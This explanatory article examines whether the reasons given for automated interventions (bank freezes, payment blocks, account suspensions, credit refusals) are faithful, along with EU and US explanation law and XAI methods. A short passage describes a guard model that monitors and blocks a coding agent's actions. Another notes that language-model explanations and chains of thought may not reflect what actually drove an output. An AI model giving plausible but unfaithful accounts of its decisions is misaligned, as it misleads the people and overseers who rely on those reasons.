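# How AI systems give reasons for their interventions, and whether those reasons are the real ones

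## What is an AI intervention, and what does giving reasons for it mean?

An AI intervention is an action by an AI system, or one it triggers, that stops, refuses, changes or flags what a person or another system was doing or asking for. Banks use such systems to refuse credit and suspend accounts, online platforms to remove posts, hospitals to raise alarms about patients, and software companies to block the actions of other software. Many interventions come with a sentence or two explaining them, called the stated reason. The stated reason sometimes describes what led the system to its decision, but sometimes it comes afterwards from a template, a clerk or another piece of software and describes something else.

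### From input to notice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with twelve US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reported a payment they had not authorised, the bank at first investigated, for example by comparing the place of the transaction with the cardholder's home, checking footage from the cash machine, or contacting the cardholder. Claims surged in the summer of 2020, and on 28 September the bank switched to an automated fraud filter. According to a *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, the filter checked each claim against three indicators, and the bank automatically rejected any claim that met at least one of them and froze the account. Cardholders in California then received a notice that attributed the rejection to fraudulent or suspicious activity but did not mention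 the freeze. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

The CFPB's press release *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes the filter as "a simple set of flags", which needs no machine learning. A trained model can replace the flags while the rest of the process stays the same. Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, uses a fraud model that combines hundreds of risk factors into a score from 0 to 99 for each payment. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives a sample record with a score of 92 and a one-line message to the seller: "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky."

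| Step | Bank of America's filter | Stripe's fraud model | What the operator can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The cardholder's claim | Hundreds of risk factors | The data as they stood at that moment |
| Score or verdict | A match with at least one of three indicators | 92 | Which indicator matched, or the score |
| Threshold or policy | Reject and freeze on any match | Block at 75 or above | The rule in force that day |
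| Action | The bank rejects the claim and freezes the account | Stripe blocks the payment | What happened, and when |
| Notice | "Fraudulent or suspicious activity" | "Too risky" | The text, and what it drew on |

At the first four steps, an operator can log a reason as the system decides. An invented reason can first appear in the notice, when someone has to turn the log into a sentence, and then in any later conversation. The bank's phone agents told some cardholders that the state unemployment agency had ordered the freeze, but the bank had started the freezes itself and had not told the agency about the filter.

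A score of 92 does not identify the factors that raised it. To find them, someone has to run a further calculation on the model, usually after the decision, and the result is a post-hoc explanation. An explanation can be right or wrong whether it is produced a second or a week after the decision. The logged score can also differ from the one the model produced. Stripe, for example, alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

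Notices tend to leave out the threshold, although it is as much a cause of the outcome as the score. According to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, businesses can choose a setting from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue", and Stripe adjusts the blocking threshold to match. A payment that fails at one shop might therefore go through at another. Bank of America's policy of freezing accounts without looking into them was itself a result of workload. An internal presentation from September 2020 acknowledged that finding fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which was "unmanageable" given the volume. A cardholder who read about suspicious activity could not have guessed that reason.

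A filled-in reason field doesn't prove that anyone acted for that reason. When an online marketplace that uses Stripe rejects a seller's account, Stripe requires the marketplace to send one of three reasons: fraud, terms of service, or other. Stripe then switches off the seller's charges and payouts. HexDocs' *Stripe.Resources.Account.Requirements*, a reference page for programmers, lists fifteen codes for why an account is disabled, and three of them are versions of "other".

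### The main kinds of intervention

Interventions that look quite different follow the same path. A lender's model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses credit to applicants who score below a cut-off. In many countries, the law then requires the lender to give reasons. An account suspension may result from a model or from an explicit rule. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* include one that pauses payouts on accounts with a high rate of disputed payments, and in that case the rule itself is the reason. On a content platform, software compares posts with the platform's policy, and the platform deletes or hides those found to break it. A clinical alarm goes off when a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold, and a nurse or doctor, rather than the patient, has to interpret it.

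The newest kind of intervention has no human recipient. A guard model checks content or a proposed action against a policy and can block it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve its actions one by one or choose an automatic mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place. If the guard blocks an action and returns a reason, the agent may use that reason to choose its next step, so a wrong reason can lead it to choose badly.

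### Scoring models, language models and chains of thought

A scoring model calculates a number from facts about a case, and the decision depends on whether that number passes a threshold. In the simplest scoring models, the number is a sum with one term for each fact, so anyone who has the formula can see what each fact contributed. A neural network puts the facts through a very large number of arithmetic steps, and no single step corresponds to a reason a person would recognise.

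A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Given a platform's rules and a user's post, it can produce a verdict and, if someone asks why, a paragraph of reasons. It generates this self-explanation the same way it generates the rest of its text. It has no log of its decision to draw on, so the fluency of an explanation is not by itself evidence that the explanation is correct.

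A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model generates before its answer. Because the answer depends on the text before it, a chain of thought can help produce the decision, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But it need not be the whole cause, because the model may also be responding to something in the input that is missing from the chain.

### Explanation and justification

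People use "reason" to mean either an explanation or a justification, and a good notice should keep the two apart. Miller's (2018) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on philosophy and psychology, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question that gives some information about an event's causal history. A justification shows why a decision is good, and it may or may not describe how anyone reached the decision. Miller takes this distinction from an earlier survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. Ordinary usage blurs the distinction. For example, *Asking Why in AI* cites the common definition of an explanation as "a reason or justification given for an action or belief". Machine learning has added to the confusion because, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out, the field has given "explanation" its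 own meaning, different from its established senses in law, philosophy and the social sciences.

A notice can justify an intervention without explaining what led to it. Dina (2026), in *X Money can cut off your account over what you post*, reported that a suspension from the social network X under its policies on child safety or on violent and hateful entities also ends access to X Money, the network's payment service, and that the company mails out the balance. A notice might read, "We have suspended you under our Violent and Hateful Entities policy. A suspension on this ground ends your access to X Money." If the user did break the policy, this notice is correct and justifies the loss of the account under the rules. But the user cannot tell from it which post triggered the suspension, what in the post counted against them, or whether a person or a classifier flagged it. If the software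 misread a joke or a news report about an extremist group, nothing in the notice would help the user show the mistake.

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, found that justifications written for people without technical training helped them judge whether a model's predictions were accurate. But a justification can mislead readers who take it for an account of what happened. Miller notes that the explainer may want to be trusted while the listener wants to understand, and a convincing account can then serve the explainer better than a true one.

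Even a request for a true explanation can be ambiguous. Miller's review finds that people who ask why something happened are nearly always asking why it happened instead of something else, often without saying what else. A Bank of America cardholder who asked "Why did you freeze my account?" might have meant "Why mine and not my neighbour's?", and the answer was that the claim had met one of the indicators. If the cardholder meant "Why didn't you just ask me for identification?", the answer was the bank's policy, which changed in March 2021, when the bank began using a block that cardholders could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself. Others may have wondered why the freeze came in mid-December. The CFPB found that for about two months that autumn, the filter flagged accounts but the freezes did not take effect as the bank had intended. When the bank discovered the problem,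 it froze most of those accounts on or about 17 December. All three answers are true, but each concerns a different step between input and notice.

### Faithful and plausible

A reason offered as an explanation can still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often mixed up. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

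An explanation can be both faithful and believable. If Bank of America had written "Our automated filter flagged your claim, and we freeze every account it flags", the explanation would have been faithful, and most cardholders would have believed it.

A faithful explanation can also be hard to believe. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) discusses a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, in which a history of asthma lowered the risk. "Low risk, partly because the patient has asthma" would have described the model correctly, but doctors would have objected, since asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous. The likely cause was that patients with asthma typically got prompt and aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. The implausible explanation was useful because it exposed a fault that the model's high accuracy had hidden.

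The phone agents' story about the state agency was plausible but unfaithful. The agency ran the benefits programme, so it could plausibly have ordered a freeze, but it had not. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations can lack both qualities. It is supposed to highlight the parts of a text that mattered to the model, but it highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Neither pattern reflects how the model decided, and the highlighted punctuation also looks unconvincing.

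Of the four, they worry most about the plausible but unfaithful explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They also warn that training software on explanations written by people favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A reader can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by studying the text, because someone who understood the model well enough to check it would not have needed the explanation. A test of faithfulness therefore has to examine the model's behaviour rather than the reader's opinion.

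Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. A one-line notice can't fully describe hundreds of risk factors, but it can still be judged by whether it includes the ones that mattered most.

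### Who reads the reason

The information a reason must contain depends on who will use it. The affected person needs to know that the intervention happened, what triggered it, and what they can do about it. Bank of America fell short on all three. It did not start sending Californians a separate letter about the freeze until December 2020. The letter came several days after the freeze, and some people never got one. To recover their accounts, they generally had to verify their identity through the state agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The Irish Times' *Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (2026) reported similar complaints from two readers who had lost access to their accounts with Revolut, a financial technology company, and struggled to get answers. They needed the same information whether software or staff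 had made the decision.

The operator (the bank, shop or hospital that uses the system) needs enough detail to catch the system's mistakes. Stripe's *Risk insights* lets a seller see some of the factors behind a score, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how often earlier payments linked to that address succeeded. A seller who knows a blocked customer is genuine can add them to an allow list so that their next payment attempt is not blocked. Operators also have a motive to withhold some of what they know from the affected person, because fraudsters can learn what to avoid from a notice that names the indicators.

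An auditor, such as a regulator, a court or the company's own inspector, checks whether the system treated thousands of cases properly, and needs records made at the time of the decisions. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, Gilfix and Gicqueau expect banks' logged alerts and review decisions to matter in lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. These records must still exist when the audit happens. Stripe keeps its risk insights for up to six months, but the CFPB issued its order against Bank of America more than 21 months after the first freezes.

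## What reasons does the law require?

People can often demand a reason when a bank rejects their loan application and, in the EU, when a platform deletes their post. These rights come from separate laws with different purposes. Some require the operator to report what its system actually did. Others only require it to name an adequate ground, such as a rule the person broke, even if the software reacted to something else.

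| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain | Must the reason be true of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU), Article 15(1)(h) | The company that makes the automated decision, or whose score largely settles it | How it used the person's data to reach the result | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU), Article 18(8) | The lender | The credit assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision | Probably, since the wording resembles the data protection rule |
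| AI Act (EU), Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes for the role, less clearly for the rest |
| Digital Services Act (EU), Article 17 | The platform or other hosting service | The facts it relied on, the rule broken and any use of automation | Only in part: an adequate ground can cover the rest |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender | The principal reasons for a refusal | Yes, but naming the factors is enough |

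### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A company can't avoid the ban just by having an employee approve each automated decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

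Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals guide how the articles are read but are not binding by themselves. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation or only to general information. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, have largely settled the matter.

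The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, decided who has to explain a credit decision. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its partners made the decisions and that it only sent them information.

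The CJEU disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it doesn't have the information. The duty to explain the score now applies to the agency, which does have it.

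The CJEU considered what that company must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency supplied nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement declined to enforce the ruling.

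CK went to court again. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, whereas the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her unable to afford €10 a month. If so, the explanation she received was worse than vague, because it described a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

The CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so a convincing account of some other calculation would not be enough. If the agency's two results differed, it had to explain the difference. The court reasoned that people cannot make full use of their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand what led to it.

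The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, but a company can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining the decision. The CJEU suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €300 a month higher. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running the altered application through it, but the explanation can still leave out a lot. A longer credit history might also have been enough, and the bank may have chosen to mention only her income.

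CK got no sure way to check what the agency told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the agency hand over the data it had processed, the formula, and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal. It held instead that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore did not allow an Austrian provision that ruled out access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. In practice, a regulator or judge may be able to test an explanation that the person has to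 take on trust. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

Regulators can also enforce the ban on automated decisions directly. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case started with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, and went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

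The authority also found, under Article 13, that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making. That article covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The finding concerns what Uber said about its system in general, so it doesn't establish that the reasons in individual deactivation notices were false. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and there is no final judgment yet.

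### Credit and high-risk AI

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't apply to a lender whose staff really weigh each application. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, applicable from 20 November 2026, covers many of those cases, because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also respond and ask for a review.

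How much detail this requires is uncertain. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that an explanation of a system's "logic" could be anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. It could describe how the model treats applicants in general or how it treated a particular applicant. For example, a model might give most weight to income overall but reject one applicant over their credit history. Górski treats the GDPR's similar wording as a guide to the directive. If courts follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lender will have to describe the process that produced the applicant's own result.

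Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision but is weaker in several ways. It applies to decisions based on the output of most kinds of stand-alone "high-risk" system, including those used in employment, education, and access to essential services. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". If managers never looked beyond a ranking program's top ten candidates, for example, the employer could not truthfully describe the program's role as minor. The phrase "main elements" is more ambiguous, since it could mean the factors the program weighed or the grounds on which the employer defends its choice.

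The right under Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides it, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from a trade association for leasing companies, notes that credit scoring counts as high-risk but that systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception. So a European bank that used a filter like Bank of America's would probably owe its customers no explanation under Article 86. Those customers would have to rely on the GDPR, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact.

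The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept its original date, in which case people have had the right since August 2026. But the article defining high-risk systems is in section 1 of Chapter III. A company could therefore argue that no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right covers no systems before then.

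### Content removal and account suspensions

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to a duty to justify. It applies when a hosting service, such as a social network, removes or demotes a post, stops payments to a user or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The service must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons that cites the law or the contract term and explains why the content breaks it. The statement must also give the facts the service relied on and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

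Some of this is explanation in the strict sense, because it describes how the decision came about. The service has to disclose whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative, and whether automated tools detected the content or helped to decide the case. But Article 17 does not require the service to report what a classifier responded to. Suppose a classifier flags a photograph because of its grainy, night-time look, which it has learned to associate with extremist videos, and the photograph also happens to show a banned symbol. A notice citing the symbol could give a sound ground for removal and point the user to the right argument for an appeal, but it would misdescribe why the classifier flagged the photograph.

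Article 17 would still rule out the notice imagined earlier, which named a policy to a suspended user of X but did not identify a post. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can exercise their right to appeal effectively.

### Credit refusals in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its rules on credit refusals are older and, on accuracy, more explicit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. Stripe's message that a payment was "too risky" would therefore not be an adequate reason for refusing a loan. But the rules cover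 only credit, so they don't apply to Stripe's blocked payments or Bank of America's freezes on prepaid debit cards.

For scoring models, the official commentary on Regulation B limits the reasons a lender may give to "factors actually scored" and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The explanation must therefore be faithful, in the sense used earlier, even if it is implausible.

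The notice can still be uninformative. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time, or why that counted against them. The lender also has some choice in how to calculate which factors were principal.

With more complex models, a lender may not be able to tell which factors mattered. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says the duty to give reasons applies even then, so a lender may not use a model whose decisions it can't accurately explain. Circular 2023-03, issued a year later, warns lenders not to tick the nearest item in the checklist of common reasons on Regulation B's sample form if it doesn't describe the actual reason.

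On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03, its clearest statement on complex models. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which both remain in force. Neither has an exception for lenders whose models are too complex to explain.

California has adopted broader rules that, from 1 January 2027, will let people ask businesses about the logic and outcome of significant automated decisions made about them. The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve special categories of data such as health.

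### Should the law require explanations or justifications?

Górski argues that lawmakers have put too much faith in technical explanations. A rejected applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% to the rejection, or receives a table of weights, may have no idea what to do next. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. He reports that lawyers were unsure how to interpret explanations that marked the influential passages in a text, and that tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike what they normally work with.

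Górski's alternative is "justifiable AI". He likens explanation to what philosophers of science call the context of discovery, and justification to what they call the context of justification. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but doesn't have to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered. A judge who relied on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard. He still reads the right to explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification, although he would leave the details of the model out of what the customer sees.

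The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks. A judge's written reasons matter because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are wrong, and litigants in later cases can hold the court to them. A bank's model, however, will score the next applicant the same way whatever reasons the bank gave in its refusal letter. If an outdated address caused the refusal but the letter plausibly cites income, the applicant will spend the appeal arguing about income. The bank might accept that argument and still reject the next application because of the address.

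Letting decision-makers choose their justifications can also conceal discrimination. Górski himself warns that apparently neutral data can stand in for race or gender, and he says technical explanations can be used to discover that a model discriminates by age. A bank that only had to justify its decisions could give every applicant a lawful ground without mentioning the factor that determined the decision.

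Górski discusses the SCHUFA judgment and national rulings, including one in which an Amsterdam court required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors. He does not discuss *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which weakens his case in two ways. The CJEU accepted that formulas are useless to most people, so a company can't satisfy the GDPR with the kind of technical output he criticises. The court also required a plain account of the process "actually applied", so a well-argued letter defending the phone company's refusal would not have met Dun & Bradstreet's duty to CK if it left out how the agency had really rated her.

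Górski wants consumers to learn something they can act on, which also requires explanations to be faithful. Advice to cancel a credit card helps only if the model would then give a different result, and no legal argument can establish that.

He is right, though, that a true explanation can leave the most important question open. "Age of automobile" may be exactly what lowered an applicant's score, but that doesn't tell the applicant why a lender should be allowed to judge people by their cars. To answer that, the lender has to defend using the factor, and the defence is relevant only if the model did use it.

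## How are reasons computed from a scoring model?

A lender that must name the factors its model actually scored needs a way to derive those factors from a single number. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) found more than a hundred methods in 30 surveys of the field. Three well-known approaches run the model again on altered versions of the case and compare the scores, without examining the model's internal workings. LIME fits a simple formula to those scores, baseline Shapley attribution divides the score among the inputs, and counterfactual search looks for the nearest version with a different outcome. Each approach requires a choice that the model does not determine, and that choice can change which reason ranks first.

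### A suspension with two causes

Suppose a payment platform scores every login for fraud using two facts. A is 1 if the user has never used the device before, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the user has never logged in from that country before, and 0 otherwise. The model is

score = 10A + 20B + 30AB

and the platform suspends the account if the score is 40 or more. AB equals 1 only when both facts are true, so the last term adds 30 points for the combination.

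| Device | Country | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 60 | Suspended |
| Known | New | 20 | Active |
| New | Known | 10 | Active |
| Known | Known | 0 | Active |

A user buys a phone on holiday, logs in, scores 60 and loses access to the account. The device adds 10 points and the country adds 20, so those parts of the score are easy to attribute. The other 30 points come from the combination, and the formula has no rule for dividing them between the device and the country. A real fraud model may have hundreds of inputs, with interactions that nobody wrote down, but the problem is the same.

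### LIME: a simple formula near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model may be too complicated to describe everywhere, but a weighted sum may still come close to it in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME finds that sum, called a local surrogate, in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person would recognise, such as the words in a post or, here, the two facts about the login.
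2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off components at random.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case.
5. Pick the few components that best predict the scores, and fit a weighted sum to them. The coefficients are the explanation.

The fit in the last step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's score, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The full objective adds a penalty for complexity, which in practice caps the number of components.

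The fraud model has only four possible inputs, so it's possible to fit the surrogate by hand. If each of them appears once and the weight halves with every fact that changes, the best fit is

g = −13.3 + 30A + 40B

LIME would therefore attribute 30 points to the device and 40 to the country. The surrogate scores the real login at 56.7 instead of 60. Its largest error, for a known device in a known country, is 13.3 points, but it gets all four outcomes right.

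These coefficients depend on σ. If all four versions have equal weight, the device gets 25 and the country 35. As σ shrinks, the figures approach 40 and 50, which are the points the score would lose if only the device, or only the country, had been familiar. The country stays ahead in this example, but in a model with more inputs, changing σ can also change the ranking. Because the second step samples at random, two runs on the same case can also produce different explanations.

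Even a rough surrogate can expose a badly trained model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labeled online posts as about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

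Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the components may be the wrong ones. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so no list of patches can explain the label. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies and showing the reader the result. For the fraud score, that would mean telling the reader that the surrogate is off by up to 13 points.

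### Baseline Shapley: dividing the difference from a reference case

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Researchers later applied his rule to models, treating the inputs as the members and the score as the proceeds. An input can't be removed from a model the way a member can leave a venture, so they also had to decide what to put in its place. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name "baseline Shapley" for the version that replaces a missing input with its value in a chosen reference case.

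The calculation starts from the reference case, replaces its values with the real ones one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. For example, a reference login from a known device in a known country scores 0. If the device changes first, the score goes from 0 to 10 and then to 60, which gives the device 10 points and the country 50. If the country changes first, the score goes from 0 to 20 and then to 60, which gives the country 20 points and the device 40. Averaging the two orders gives the device (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and the country (50 + 20) / 2 = 35.

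For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their reference values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half. Each extra input doubles the number of model runs, so an exact calculation for 20 inputs takes about a million runs.

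The argument for this rule is that it guarantees certain properties. The contributions add up to the whole difference in score between the case and the reference. An input that the model ignores gets zero. Two inputs get equal shares if they play the same role in the formula and have the same values as each other in both the case and the reference. This is why the 30 points for the combination split into 15 for the device and 15 for the country. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that this is the only rule that has these properties and also meets some conditions on linearity, units and direction.

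But the proof takes the reference case as given, and someone has to choose it.

| Reference login | Its score | Device's contribution | Country's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known device, known country | 0 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| New device, known country | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Known device, new country | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the reference login also came from a new device, but at home, the device contributes nothing to the difference in score, and the notice would list only the country as a reason. If the reference login came from a known device abroad, the notice would list only the new phone. Both calculations describe the model correctly. Miller found that people who ask why something happened often leave unsaid what they are comparing it with, and the reference case supplies that comparison. The first calculation answers "Why did you suspend me, and not a customer who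 bought a new phone at home?", and the second answers "Why did you suspend me, and not a customer who took an old phone on holiday?"

Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as an advantage. For a rejected loan applicant, the lender could pick a reference case that shares everything the applicant can't change, such as their age. The whole difference in score is then attributed to things they can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma. But the same choice can hide a reason, because if the reference case always has the applicant's own age, age contributes zero for every applicant, however heavily the model penalises it. A US lender that did this would risk breaking the rule in Regulation B's commentary against leaving out a principal factor.

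Other versions of the method replace the single reference case with an average over the data. In conditional Shapley attribution, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as standard, a missing input takes the values it tends to have in cases that share the known inputs. If half of the platform's logins involve both a new device and a new country, and the other half involve neither, the average score is 30 and the suspended user is 30 points above it. Learning that the device is new also reveals that the country is new, and vice versa, so whichever fact comes first accounts for all 30 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact 15 points, even though the model puts more weight on the country.

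Conditional attribution doesn't rely on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, as baseline Shapley may. But it can attribute part of the score to an input the model doesn't use, just because that input is correlated with one it does use. When Sundararajan and Najmi tested it on a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, it gave all seven nonzero contributions. Baseline Shapley is therefore safer for US credit notices, which are limited to factors actually scored. *Explaining Risks* (2025) also favors baseline Shapley for financial models, because it preserves more of the properties that justify using Shapley values.

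### Counterfactual search: the nearest case with another outcome

The third approach skips the division of points and looks for a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it partly because they doubted that local surrogates were suitable for the public. They found that such surrogates can give widely varying estimates of importance even for a model with one input. Their method looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

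λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case, y′ is the score the person would have needed, and d is the distance between the two cases. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is near enough to the target. It can get stuck on a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

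The distance they suggest is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a €300 change in income count for little if incomes differ by thousands. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. When they measured distance with plain squared differences, the nearest case with an average result had an LSAT score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. When they used the weighted distance for the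 same student and network, the nearest such case had an LSAT score of 34.9 and no other change.

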